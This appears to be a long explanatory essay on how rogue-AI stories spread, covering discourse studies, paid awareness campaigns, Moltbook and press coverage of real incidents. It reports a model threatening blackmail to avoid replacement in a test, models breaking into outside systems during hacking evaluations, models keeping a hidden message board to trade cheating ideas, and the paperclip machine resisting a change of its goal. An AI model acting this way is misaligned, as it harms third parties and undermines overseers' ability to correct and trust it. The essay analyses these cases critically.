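The finding that existential risk dominated is also only about talk of AI risk, which may be a small share of all talk about AI. In a hypothetical month, 100,000 people tweet about AI, 2,000 of them mention a risk, and 1,200 of those mention extinction. Existential risk then makes up 60% of the talk about AI risk but only 1.2% of the talk about AI.

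The secondary effects that Neri and Cozman describe include a White House policy initiative and new institutes and companies. Some may be the opposite of what the people giving the warnings wanted. Anthis and colleagues cite a 2023 post in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, credited Eliezer Yudkowsky with a critical part in the decision to start the company. Yudkowsky is one of the best-known advocates of slowing AI down. Anthis and colleagues suggest that when people repeat the message "superintelligence is coming, so we need strict regulation", they can drop the second half, so investors hear only the first.

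Newspapers seem to have taken up the subject later than Twitter users. A search described on a University of Nottingham blog found over 2,000 English-language news articles on AI and existential risk since 2005, with a marked increase from around 2017. The search counted articles, while Neri and Cozman looked at what people associated with AI, so the two dates don't contradict each other.

### What word clusters can show

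The study by Anthis and colleagues continues the story from January 2018, with tweets up to April 2023 and newspaper articles up to June 2024. Their software first turned each word into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that words people use in similar contexts have similar vectors. It then looked for a smaller set of vectors, called discourse atoms, from which it could approximately rebuild every word:

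word ≈ (weight₁ × atom₁) + (weight₂ × atom₂) + …

Each word uses only a few atoms. To see what an atom is about, a researcher looks at the words whose vectors lie nearest to it and gives the cluster a name. Here are five of the clusters that Anthis and colleagues published:

| Researchers' label | Source | Nearest words |
|---|---|---|
| Existential Risk | Twitter | take over, destroy, utopia, singularity, wipe out |
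| Killer Robots | Twitter | killerrobots, cyberdigest, putin, pentagon, disinformation |
| Sci-fi Movies | Twitter | movie, robocop, film, bumblebee, terminator |
| X-risk Campaigns | News | campaign to stop, our everyday, doomsday, originally appeared, autonomous weapons |
| Vacuums | Twitter | ecovacs, roborock, eufy, vacuums, vacuum |

"Utopia" is grouped with "wipe out" because people use both when they speculate about the distant future, and the method groups words by context, regardless of whether they are hopeful. The film cluster also includes a friendly robot, Bumblebee from *Transformers*. "X-risk" is short for existential risk, but most of the informative words in that cluster point to the campaign against autonomous weapons, which is mainly about how armies might deliberately use them.

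The clusters show that Twitter users had a recognisable vocabulary for existential risk, but not how much of the conversation it took up. The method can produce 100 or 200 clusters before they stop making sense, so even a narrow topic such as robot vacuum cleaners can have its own. Anthis and colleagues describe the clusters as "building blocks" that people combine as they like, so one tweet can draw on several.

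For 36 of the Twitter clusters, Anthis and colleagues tracked how often up to 50 associated words appeared over time. These counts help show whether a vocabulary is becoming more common, but they are harder to use for estimating the share of tweets about existential risk. "Take over" also appears when people say that robots will take over their jobs. The total is also hard to interpret because the search terms included "bot", "big data" and "self-driving car". Existential risk would make up a larger share of tweets about advanced AI alone.

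Reading the sentences avoids some of these problems. For *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024), two people coded 400 randomly chosen news sentences that mentioned danger, half from before ChatGPT's release and half from after. AI was the source of the danger in about a third of the earlier sentences (35% for one coder and 31% for the other) and about two-thirds of the later ones (64% and 67.5%). Much of the increase came from specific dangers such as fraud, but very broad or unspecified threats from AI also roughly doubled, to around 30%. Some of those were probably about takeover, but a sentence that calls AI "a threat to society" could refer to many other dangers.

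Surveys from around the same time suggest that most worries were more ordinary. *Balancing risks and benefits* (Kouloukoui, de Marcellis-Warin and Warin, 2025) combined surveys of about 1,000 people in 2018 and another 1,000 in 2021 with some 7.5 million tweets. Respondents' concerns included privacy and cyber-attacks (87% each), the dehumanisation of services (86%) and job loss (82%). Twitter users also raised ethical questions and the use of algorithms. These findings differ from Neri and Cozman's, but the comparison is limited because people answering a questionnaire about privacy don't choose the topic, as people tweeting do, and the study periods overlap by only a year.

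People online also amplify those ordinary worries, which don't involve a machine escaping human control. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) describes how people who discuss chatbots online tell one another to "check the discussion" or see what others are saying, and build long chains of consequences. Their examples include invented local news stories that readers take for real, chatbots that make traditional websites disappear, and disputes over historical facts.

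### What the hashtags are about

People with very different complaints use the same hashtags, and few of those complaints are mainly about AI takeover. This limits the advantage hashtags should have over word clusters, which is that the person posting has labelled the subject.

#KillerRobots is chiefly about war. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, uses the phrase to argue for a treaty on weapons that choose and attack targets without human control. The one-word form "killerrobots" in the Twitter cluster is almost certainly this hashtag with its # removed, since Anthis and colleagues stripped out punctuation, and its neighbours include Putin and the Pentagon. A weapon that kills the people its army wants dead is frightening, but it isn't a rogue AI.

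#PauseAI comes closest to takeover. It is both a demand and the name of a protest movement, founded in 2023, that wants to halt the training of the most powerful AI systems until developers can show they are safe. Fear of losing control of such systems is central to its case, though its supporters also talk about jobs and misinformation.

#StopAI and #AISlop cover a wider range of complaints. "Slop" is slang for low-quality AI-generated text, pictures and video, which people make on purpose, usually for money or attention. IBTimes UK's *From #AISlop to Parliament* found both tags, along with #AntiAI, circulating on TikTok, Instagram and X among posts about deepfakes, data centres, copyright and job losses. The same article describes a campaign called Stealing Isn't Innovation, in which about 800 signatories, including members of the band R.E.M., objected to AI companies training systems on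 copyrighted work without consent or payment. An illustrator it quotes, A. Smith, wanted legal protections and accepted that AI was already here.

Some of this material uses rogue AI imagery. One widely shared clip, associated with a campaign called Pull The Plug, shows a humanoid robot in a role-play "shooting" a person with a fake gun. IBTimes UK found alarm and some hopelessness in the comments. The clip looks like a scene from a film about rogue AI, but the robot was playing a part that people had set up, so it is weak evidence of a machine acting against anyone's wishes.

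The clip had more than 300,000 views. A TikTok edit about the use of the chatbot Grok to make sexual deepfakes of people without their consent had over 2.2 million likes, and a video normally has many more views than likes. On these figures, the deepfake video reached roughly seven times as many people or more. But IBTimes UK chose both examples and did not count posts by subject, so they don't show how much of the discussion under any hashtag is about takeover.

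### Paying creators to spread the warning

Some campaigners think they need to draw more public attention to AI takeover because people are focused on other problems. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes a change of strategy among people who worry about AI takeover. For about a decade, wealthy donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars on persuading elite institutions to take existential risk seriously. That helped people who shared the concern find work in AI companies, universities and government, but it had much less effect on public opinion. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans now working on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among possible concerns about AI, behind job losses and the effect on human relationships.

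ControlAI, a British nonprofit that campaigns for limits on superintelligence, has drawn far more views through YouTube creators than on its own channel. The channel's videos from 2025 and 2026 had received just over 8,000 views in total. One paid collaboration with a YouTube creator in 2025 received 1.6 million, and an episode of the popular science programme SciShow that ControlAI sponsored received 1.8 million. ControlAI's chief executive, Andrea Miotti, told the Inquirer that there was a "massive awareness gap" and that people now get much of their information from creators.

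The comparison shows the value of putting a warning on a channel that already has an audience. SciShow's regular viewers would have watched something on the channel that week anyway, so the 1.8 million figure can't be taken as the number of people who sought out a warning about AI, or even the number who paid attention to one. Finding out whether a warning changes anyone's mind or moves them to act requires a different kind of test.

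Other organisations have made similar investments. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects since it launched a digital media programme in 2025, and plans to spend $100,000 a month, according to its application form. The Frame Fellowship in Berkeley, California, supports experienced creators for eight weeks on condition that 60% of what they make in that time is about AI's effects on society. Content about job losses counts towards the 60%, and one fellow, Janet Oganah, mostly discusses AI in terms of work. About 70% of her TikTok audience are women, and many of her viewers are in East Africa or the African diaspora. She thinks her viewers might not otherwise hear from the people in Berkeley.

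Campaigners have also learned to avoid jargon. Jeffrey Ladish, who once worked at Anthropic and now runs the nonprofit Palisade Research, told the fellows that nobody outside the field understands terms like "recursive self-improvement" (AI that makes itself better at making AI). He has more success with "I think we might all die" when he talks to strangers in bars.

Drew Spartz, whose YouTube channel Species has more than 300,000 subscribers, described a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being switched off. The video flopped at first. Spartz then found a detail deep in Anthropic's research paper and replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", and the video got 10 million views. One case isn't enough to establish that the new word caused the success, but it gives creators an obvious reason to lead with the most frightening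 detail in a paper. Spartz has since moved towards stories about how AI might take over, because he thinks stories about disaster evoke "the most primal caveman emotion".

### Is the alarm manufactured?

Supporters of the AI industry describe these warnings as an organised effort to frighten people. David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' negative feelings about AI. Campaigners do pay for videos, and they consider reach when choosing what to emphasise. The Inquirer also reports that most AI experts see no scientific support for claims of *imminent* danger to all of humanity, although it cites no survey of them.

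It's harder to show that the campaigns created the public's dislike of AI. If they were trying to create a panic about extinction, the Seismic Foundation's ranking suggests that they had made little progress. Axios notes that Americans were turning against AI over jobs, power bills and data centres long before extinction became a mainstream subject. The biggest warning of 2026 also began with a resignation. Coxon's posts had over 90 times as many views as the SciShow episode, though X and YouTube count views differently.

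Paid creators don't necessarily share their sponsors' views. Hank Green, the YouTube star behind SciShow, said he wanted to expose viewers to a range of opinions, and pointed to his unsponsored interviews with critics of AI hype and with a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone. He told the Inquirer that he leaned towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill us, which someone who saw only the sponsored episode might not know.

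Another accusation is that AI companies spread the fear themselves because it makes their products seem powerful. Axios reported that many people saw Hubinger's reply to Coxon as either a terrible blunder or "fear marketing", weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon said that he had left two months before any of his equity vested and had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. That is a good defence of Coxon, but it doesn't clear colleagues who stayed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and has criticised its safety practices, denies that campaigners raise the alarm to help the companies, but he sees a risk that many campaigners are too close to the companies to propose anything that would really hurt them.

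The most serious charge against warnings of extinction is that they encourage violence. After someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home, industry figures including OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, blamed inflammatory rhetoric from "doomers". Posts about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* had appeared on a Substack account under the suspect's name.

The worry is reasonable, because a person who believes that a company is about to kill everyone may come to see an attack on it as self-defence. But the Substack posts, if they are the suspect's, show only that the suspect knew the argument. Many other people know it and have attacked nobody, and one case can't show how much the rhetoric contributed compared with whatever else was going on in that person's life. Many people inside the industry give similar warnings, so a rule against talking about catastrophe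 for fear of inspiring an attacker would apply to them too. In July 2026, according to Lichtenberg, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, signed a letter asking the US government to support ways of "deliberately pacing" AI development.

What campaigners tell people to do may matter more than how frightening their warnings are. Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon's posts were another doomsday message that left the public anxious and unsure what to do. ControlAI at least gives its supporters a lawful way to act. It lobbies politicians, and IBTimes UK reports that more than 100 British parliamentarians from several parties have backed its call for stronger safeguards.

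The AI industry also spends money on persuasion. Meta, OpenAI and technology investors allied with President Trump have backed super PACs, American political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on campaigning. These groups accuse the "doomers" of holding back American progress and promoting regulation that would favour Anthropic. The accusation has some basis, because Anthropic received early investment from Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, two of the AI safety movement's main donors. But Anthropic says all AI companies, including itself, need more scrutiny. The Inquirer calls the super PACs "deep-pocketed" but gives no total to compare with the Future of Life Institute's $100,000 a month.

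Merve Hickok, who runs the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a nonprofit concerned with fairness and accountability, objects to the money on both sides. She argues that it has polarised the field and led policymakers to see AI safety as something to either embrace or resist, when AI's effects on civil rights need more of their attention.

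## How an incident becomes a rogue AI story

Jacob Coxon meant his posts as a warning. Other rogue AI stories begin with something a machine wrote or did, and become warnings only as people share them. Someone posts a strange piece of output without its context, and other people read intentions into it. If a well-known person then calls it extraordinary, news outlets report it, and any correction comes after the coverage.

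### Facebook's negotiating bots

In 2017, researchers at Facebook and Georgia Tech trained chatbots to bargain with each other over books, hats and balls, and the bots drifted away from ordinary English. In an example from *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (Kahn, 2026), a bot would write something like "i i can i i i everything else", meaning that it would take three items and the other bot could have the rest.

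The drift came from reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out actions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Suppose a bot earns a point for every ball it gets, and its partner hands over two balls as readily for "ball ball" as for "Could I have two balls, please?" Both messages earn two points, so training doesn't favour the longer one. Unless the researchers also reward good English, the bots can settle on any code that gets deals done.

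Kahn explains that the Facebook researchers changed the bots' training because they wanted bots that could bargain with people, who have no use for a code that only bots understand. The research continued, but many reports suggested that Facebook had shut the bots down because it feared they had gone rogue. The Telegraph's headline was "Facebook shuts down robots after they invent their own language", and a business publication called the language a "creepy preview of our potential future".

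The press added the motive to a real chat log. There is no mention of fear in the Telegraph's headline, but anyone who remembers why the astronauts in *2001* wanted to disconnect HAL can infer it.

Despite the correction, the subject has some basis in fact. Researchers have seen agents develop their own signals in several other experiments, including one that Igor Mordatch and Pieter Abbeel published at OpenAI. Kahn thinks future agents that keep learning from each other might communicate in ways people would struggle to monitor.

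### Moltbook

On 28 January 2026 the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook, a forum modelled on Reddit where AI agents post and humans may only observe. Most of the agents ran on OpenClaw, free software that connects a language model to a user's computer and accounts. Within days people were sharing screenshots of agents that claimed to be conscious or preached a lobster-themed religion called Crustafarianism. In one thread an agent wrote that "the humans are screenshotting us", and others proposed a private language for agents.

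Elon Musk called Moltbook "the very early stages of the singularity". Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI and former head of AI at Tesla, called it "the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing I have seen recently". (AI researchers use "takeoff" to mean a rapid rise in AI's abilities.) The screenshots Karpathy quoted were fake, according to Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook*. Other popular fakes included a post in which an agent seemed to publish its owner's credit card details.

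Harlan Stewart, who works in communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, looked into the three most viral screenshots of AI agents discussing private communication. Live Science's *What is Moltbook?* reported that two led back to people marketing AI messaging apps and that the third showed "a post that doesn't exist". Stewart's findings undercut evidence that his employer had reason to welcome, since the institute is a nonprofit best known for warning that advanced AI could wipe out humanity.

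Karpathy also backtracked, acknowledging that many of the posts might be fake (Fortune, 2026). He agreed on X that the site was "a dumpster fire", mainly because it put users' private data at risk.

Corrections can also leave out context. In an article on the hysteria, Kahn mocks a "normally sober science website" for the headline "A social network for AI threatens a 'total purge' of humanity". The headline on Live Science's page continues "but some experts say it's a hoax", though the site may have added that part later. The phrase "total purge" came from a manifesto by an agent named "evil".

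### Who wrote the posts?

People could easily post on Moltbook. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) summarises security researchers' findings that about 17,000 human accounts controlled the 1.5 million agents the site claimed, and that an unsecured database let outsiders post as any of them. Users could also post through their own bots without exploiting a security hole. The Daily Dot described screenshots in which someone on X showed how they had directed their bot to post a plan to "overthrow humanity".

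Owners also shape what their agents write without giving direct orders. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) explains that owners write configuration files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. Even when a language model wrote every word of a menacing post, its owner may have asked for a menacing character.

Li tried to separate the agents that ran by themselves from those with people behind them, using the timing of their posts. OpenClaw agents wake at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, while a person may prompt an agent at any moment. Li's measure is the coefficient of variation:

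coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps between posts ÷ average gap

An agent that posts five times at intervals of exactly four hours scores 0. If three of the gaps are one hour and the fourth is thirteen, the average is still four hours, but the score is about 1.3. Li treated scores below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and scores above 1 as a sign of human influence. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% showed signs of autonomy, 54.8% showed signs of human influence, and the rest were unclear.

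Li then looked for the first account to post about each of six viral themes. None of these accounts was clearly autonomous. Three of the themes (consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency promotion) began with accounts that posted irregularly. The first anti-human manifesto came from an account whose score of 0.88 fell in the unclear range.

A shutdown provided another clue. The site went offline for about 44 hours after the security failure, and when it returned, owners had to reconnect their agents. Li compared how common the themes were before and after:

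| Theme | Before the shutdown | After | Fell by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| "My human" (agents talking about their owners) | 17.2% | 4.4% | 3.9 |
| Consciousness | 10.2% | 4.0% | 2.5 |
| Secret languages | 0.75% | 0.48% | 1.6 |
| Crustafarianism | 0.51% | 0.18% | 2.9 |
| Hostility to humans | 0.43% | 0.06% | 7.2 |

Li takes the steep fall in anti-human posts as strong evidence that those posts had depended on people. That is plausible, since anyone who had been making a bot threaten humanity for fun might not bother to set it up again. But every theme in the table became less common, and some of the decline may only reflect people tiring of the joke. Posts about secret languages, the subject of the screenshots Stewart checked, fell least, and Li calls their origin mixed.

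The timing method also has weaknesses. An agent might post irregularly because its server keeps crashing. Li expected promotional wording and the owners' Twitter profiles to line up with irregular timing, but neither did, so the shutdown is the main check on the method. Li writes in one passage that the human-influenced agents returned first after the shutdown, and in another that the automatic ones did. The study gives good reason to doubt that machines started the viral themes by themselves, but the evidence is too weak to support Li's conclusion that the viral stories were "overwhelmingly human-driven".

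The screenshots were also a very unrepresentative sample. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) analysed nine days of activity by 27,269 agents and sorted their posts by keyword. It counted 13,644 posts with pro-human expressions and 646 with anti-human ones, a ratio of 21 to 1. Roughly nine posts in ten contained neither. The anti-human posts still averaged about 72 a day, enough to supply people looking for something frightening to share.

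Zhang and colleagues note that the anti-human posts were often satirical, which a keyword search can't detect. The pro-human count may also be inflated. Moltbook's instructions suggested that agents "share something you helped your human with today", so an agent that wrote warmly about its owner may simply have been following them. The ratio is good evidence that the forum wasn't full of bots plotting against people, but it doesn't measure how agents regard people.

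A high score on Moltbook is poor evidence that thousands of agents liked a post. The highest-scoring post in the dataset, "NUCLEAR WAR", had 730,718 upvotes, and the next three urged agents to awaken or break free. Those three came from accounts called SlimeZone, EnronEnjoyer and MilkMan, which Li had identified, along with a fourth, as the source of 32% of all comments on the site. These accounts often commented on the same post within seconds of each other, which suggests that one person controlled them with automated scripts. Another post included working code for exploiting a flaw in the voting system.

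Even so, Platformer thought that bots wrote much of what was on Moltbook. It reported that the blogger Scott Alexander connected an agent to the site and found that it wrote much the same sort of thing as the others. It also pointed out that Claude, the model behind many of the agents, tends to drift into discussing consciousness when it talks to copies of itself.

### Why bots repeat the plot

A language model produces text that is likely to follow the text it is given. When that text identifies it as an AI agent on a forum for AI agents, its training data contains few real examples of what comes next, because such forums hardly existed, but many stories about robots that become conscious and turn on their makers. Kahn suggests this is one reason the agents wrote like robots in science fiction. Another is that people on Reddit often ask to continue a conversation in private, so an agent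 imitating them might do the same.

The training data probably also includes news coverage of the 2017 experiment. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers who ran the experiment, told Kahn that with Moltbook "we're hearing an echo of an echo of an echo". If Batra is right, the press turned a bargaining shorthand into a story about secret robot languages, later models learned from the story, and their imitations of it produced new headlines.

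The two cases otherwise have little in common. Facebook's bots were still in training and developed a shorthand because it earned rewards. The agents on Moltbook used models that were no longer learning, and they asked in plain English for a secret language.

Once one agent had raised the subject, others could easily continue it. Dube, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined the OpenClaw software in *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* and found that an agent's posts depend mainly on its identity files, its instructions and the text it has just been shown. When an agent replies to a post about robot consciousness, that post is part of the text it has just been shown. They argue that what looks like agents learning from each other is mostly this kind of short-term reaction.

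They also found that fear was the most common emotion in non-neutral posts and comments, at 42.6%. They suggest this is because agents describe their own situation in language learned entirely from humans. Like Kahn's explanation, this fits the posts but remains a hypothesis. Researchers could test it directly by training two otherwise identical models, one with no stories or news about rogue AI in its training data, and comparing what they write on the same forum.

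An agent that is only imitating a film plot may still do harm, because an OpenClaw agent may have access to its owner's files, messages and bank account. Kahn points out that if such an agent can take real actions, it may not matter much to its victims whether it is acting out a film or has a plan of its own. The more immediate danger on Moltbook came from people. In a sample of 228,684 posts, 10a Labs found 3,378 with malicious content such as scams and attempts to steal passwords, but most of the famous screenshots were about robots rebelling.

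### When there is a real event behind the story

In May 2025 Anthropic reported on a test in which its model Claude Opus 4 acted as an assistant at an invented company. When the model learned that an engineer was about to replace it, it often threatened to reveal the engineer's affair. The model produced the threats itself, but Anthropic's testers had invented the engineer, written the emails that revealed the affair, and designed the scenario to leave the model few other ways to avoid replacement.

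People can easily leave out a setting like that when they retell the story. Someone who saw only the word "murder" in the title of Drew Spartz's video could reasonably have thought that someone had died. Calling the test "just fiction" would also be misleading, because it showed that a model could choose blackmail in some conditions. That is useful to know before companies give such models access to real email, although the test could not establish how often this would happen in ordinary use.

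The events of July 2026 involved real victims. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI (2026) said the models were "hyperfocused" on a solution and went to "extreme lengths" for a narrow testing goal. It called the breach an "unprecedented cyber incident" but did not use the word "rogue".

Some headlines attributed the word "rogue" to OpenAI anyway, including *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026), from the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, and Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*. The word "admits" in the second headline makes it sound like a confession. The Week's *Rogue AI* (2026) carried the line "OpenAI technology has a mind of its own". However, the models were pursuing the task they had been given, which is why Alan Woodward rejected the word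 "rogue".

The models met only half of the stricter definition of "rogue". They acted against the wishes of the people responsible for them, but OpenAI's account doesn't describe them resisting anyone who tried to stop them. OpenAI's own language wasn't neutral either. "Hyperfocused" describes a state of mind, and it could lead readers to imagine a machine with a will of its own even without the headlines.

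Anthropic responded to the news by reviewing 141,006 of its own test runs. It found that in six of them, across three separate incidents, Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems while searching for a secret hidden in a simulated network. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the models were told they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left them connected. According to Anthropic, no model deliberately tried to escape, and the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values.

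ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026) added in its headline that the models had acted "on their own", which was fair if it meant that nobody had directed each step. "Escaped" was more misleading, because the models had used a connection that people had left open. Nolan (2026) likewise wrote in *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing* that they "broke out". Other coverage, such as CRN's *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack*, kept Anthropic's qualification in a section headed "Not A Deliberate Hack".

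That heading alone would be too reassuring. One of the three models continued its attack after recognising that its target was real. Another suspected that it was on the real internet but then convinced itself again that it was in a simulation. The newest model stopped when it realised the target was real. This account comes from Anthropic, which was judging its own products. The company said it was discussing an independent review with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, including access to all the transcripts.

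### How people online responded

After OpenAI's disclosure, many people compared the incident to films. The Associated Press article on "Skynet Day", by Kellman and Bahr, also mentioned the velociraptors of *Jurassic Park* learning to open a door. Fortune's headline for the article used the name as if it were established, while AsiaOne ran the same text under the headline *For some, so-called Skynet Day came too close to sci-fi* (2026). The article itself said that the Skynet of the films "is not at hand".

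Logan Graham, who leads the team at Anthropic that tests its models for dangerous abilities, told colleagues to remember the breach as "the first true AI safety incident". In *Open AI plays down 'rogue' incident*, published on the British satirical site NewsBiscuit, cliveoseman (2026) welcomed "our new robot overlords" and asked only that they make humanity's end quick and painless.

Others suspected a publicity stunt. In *Suspicion Grows About OpenAI's Tale About Its Rogue Hacker AI*, Wilkins (2026) called the disclosure a familiar case of a technology company using scare tactics. Wilkins quoted John Thickstun, a Cornell University computer scientist, who recalled that in 2019 OpenAI described its language model GPT-2 as too dangerous to release. Thickstun saw this as the start of a pattern: "loudly proclaim how dangerous AI is, and investors will hear how powerful it is."

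A company can profit from describing a real danger. Hugging Face had detected the break-in and made it public before OpenAI announced that its models were responsible, so a hoax would have needed Hugging Face's cooperation. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, called it "quite mind-blowing" that the attack had happened autonomously. Hugging Face is also an AI company with its own interests, but it had little to gain from news of a break-in to its servers. Platformer called the period after the disclosure a big week for "AI denialism".

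The argument continued into the autumn, when Higgins (2026) criticised observers for uncritically accepting the industry's account. *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* argued that the agents had not been "hacking" but following a logical path that nobody had properly closed off. That fairly describes Anthropic's incidents but doesn't fit OpenAI's account of its own, in which the models had no direct internet access and got out through a previously unknown software flaw. Using stolen passwords to break into a server is hacking even if the motive isn't sinister.

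The same person could believe the breach happened, blame OpenAI's poor security and find the overlords joke funny, so these reactions don't divide neatly into alarm and dismissal.

### What a screenshot leaves out

In January, people shared pictures of AI agents asking for a place to talk in private, and some of the most popular were fake. In August, The Washington Post's *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026) reported that a group of OpenAI's models had set up a "secret internal message board" during tests that spring and used it to swap ideas about cheating. Staff didn't notice for weeks. A screenshot of that message board might have looked much like the fakes, and readers who had learned to laugh those off would probably have dismissed it too.

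A reader who sees only a picture of the text can tell almost nothing about what happened. Strange or menacing wording doesn't help, since anyone can write it or ask a bot to. Even proof that a machine wrote the text doesn't tell the reader much. Facebook's chat log and the threats in Anthropic's test were both authentic, but readers needed more explanation than a picture could hold to understand them.

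Most people can do two of Stewart's checks: finding the original post, and finding out whether the person behind the account is selling something. These checks help, but they don't catch everything. Suppose someone sees 100 alarming screenshots in a year, and five show what they seem to show. If the checks expose 60 of the 95 misleading ones, 40 screenshots remain, and the chance that a given one is genuine rises from 5% to 12.5%. The user who told a bot to plan the overthrow of humanity might pass both checks, because the post existed and the user may not have been selling anything.

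It helps more to know what the AI was told to do, and whether it did anything beyond producing words. Actions usually leave traces that other people can examine. Hugging Face had records of a break-in, and OpenAI's own investigation then matched the break-in to OpenAI's models. Outsiders had more trouble confirming Anthropic's incidents, because the two organisations Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed anything until it told them. A screenshot rarely includes any of this, so it is often sensible to suspend judgment until someone other than the person sharing it has investigated.

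### Do false alarms weaken later warnings?

An old warning can make people doubt a new one. OpenAI warned about GPT-2, and seven years later Thickstun cited that warning as a reason to distrust the company's account of a real break-in. Someone who felt foolish for believing the Moltbook screenshots might be slower to believe the next story.

But the false alarm in January didn't stop news organisations around the world from covering the Hugging Face breach in July. Stewart, who had exposed the false alarm, still said in The Verge's *Humans are infiltrating the social network for AI bots* that AI scheming "is a real thing that we should care about". The false alarm may even have made some readers more worried, if they remembered the frightening screenshots and never saw the corrections.

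A person who has seen a dozen fake screenshots from anonymous accounts can reasonably doubt the next one. But it would be a mistake to extend the same doubt to a report in which a company names its own models and the victim confirms the attack, because the people who faked the screenshots had no part in that report.

These examples can't show which reaction is more common, because they don't measure how much the same people trusted such warnings before and after a false alarm. Researchers have run an experiment on readers told about AI-only social media, and a similar design could address the question. One group would read the Moltbook story with its correction, a second would read it without the correction, and a third would read something unrelated. All three would then read the same account of the Hugging Face breach and rate how credible and how worrying they found it. If the first group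 found it less credible than the third, the false alarm would have reduced trust in the later warning, and the second group's answers would help show whether the story or the correction was responsible.

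## What memes and jokes about AI takeover say

The people who faked Moltbook screenshots wanted viewers to think an AI had written them, but memes about AI takeover rarely depend on such deception. Viewers know that ChatGPT doesn't have tentacles and that no machine is turning the planet into paperclips. Three of the best-known of these memes began as arguments, and all three arguments changed as people shared them.

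### The paperclip maximiser

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, described a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. If well-meaning programmers gave it that goal by mistake, it might convert "first all of earth and then increasing portions of space" into paperclip factories. Bostrom wanted to show that an artificial mind need not have humanlike motives.

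The machine would also resist any attempt to change its goal. Suppose the programmers notice their mistake and try to make it care about staplers instead. The machine judges this plan by its current goal, and because the change would lead to fewer paperclips, it tries to stop them. It is therefore a rogue AI in the strict sense, although it isn't hostile to anyone.

Bostrom offered the same reasoning as a reassurance, because a machine that began with a friendly goal would have a reason to keep it. He limited the argument to machines with a definite top goal and pointed out that humans, with their competing drives, may not have one. Today's chatbots may not have one either, since their makers train them with examples and ratings instead of writing a single goal into the code.

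Most retellings leave out how the machine becomes so powerful. Bostrom assumed a superintelligence that outperforms the best human minds in practically every field and could invent technologies that nobody else could counter. Without that assumption, people could stop the paperclip machine by unplugging it. Retellings also leave out the paper's conclusion. Bostrom thought the safest course was to build a superintelligence with great care but "as soon as possible", because it could protect people from other dangers, such as advanced nanotechnology in the hands of armies or terrorists. A campaigner who uses the paperclip example to argue for a pause is therefore citing a paper in which Bostrom recommended something close to the opposite.

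People also disagree about the moral of the story. An entry on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on getting AI systems to do what people intend, describes the common version, in which humans give the machine the wrong goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was discussing a similar example around 2003, says the intended lesson was about a machine that ends up with a different goal from the one people tried to give it. For instance, a system rewarded for pleasing customers might come to pursue some meaningless pattern that happened to go with pleased customers during training.

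More careful instructions would help if people chose an AI's goal badly, but they might not help at all if nobody chose it. The common version still has some basis in Bostrom's paper, where he blames programmers who "make a big mistake in designing its goal system".

In 2017 the game designer Frank Lantz turned the story into a browser game, *Universal Paperclips*. Players act as the machine, starting by clicking a button to make one paperclip at a time and eventually using up the universe. They can finish the game without disliking humanity, just by wanting the number on the screen to go up, which makes the game closer to Bostrom's point than *The Terminator* is.

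### Roko's basilisk

In July 2010 a user called Roko posted an argument on LessWrong, a forum about rational thinking that Yudkowsky had founded. Roko suggested that a benevolent superintelligence might one day punish people who had known about existential risks but hadn't given all their spare money to reducing them. People who foresaw the punishment would donate more, which would make a good outcome more likely. The argument became known as Roko's basilisk, after a legendary reptile that kills with a glance, because if it worked, hearing it would put a person in danger.

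A threat from the future sounds impossible, since nothing a machine does later can cause people to act differently now. Alignment Forum's *Roko's basilisk* explains why Roko thought otherwise, using a game called the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose separately whether to cooperate or defect. Your winnings are:

| | The other player cooperates | The other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | $10 | $0 |
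| You defect | $15 | $1 |

Defecting pays more whatever the other player does, so two players who reason this way end up with $1 each. Suppose the other player is an exact copy of you. The copy will choose whatever you choose, so you can't get $15 or $0. You get $10 if you cooperate and $1 if you defect, so cooperating is better, even though neither player's choice causes the other's.

Yudkowsky had proposed a theory of rational choice that recommends cooperating in such cases. Roko applied it to threats. If a person today could work out exactly how a future AI makes decisions, that knowledge might give the AI power over that person before the AI existed.

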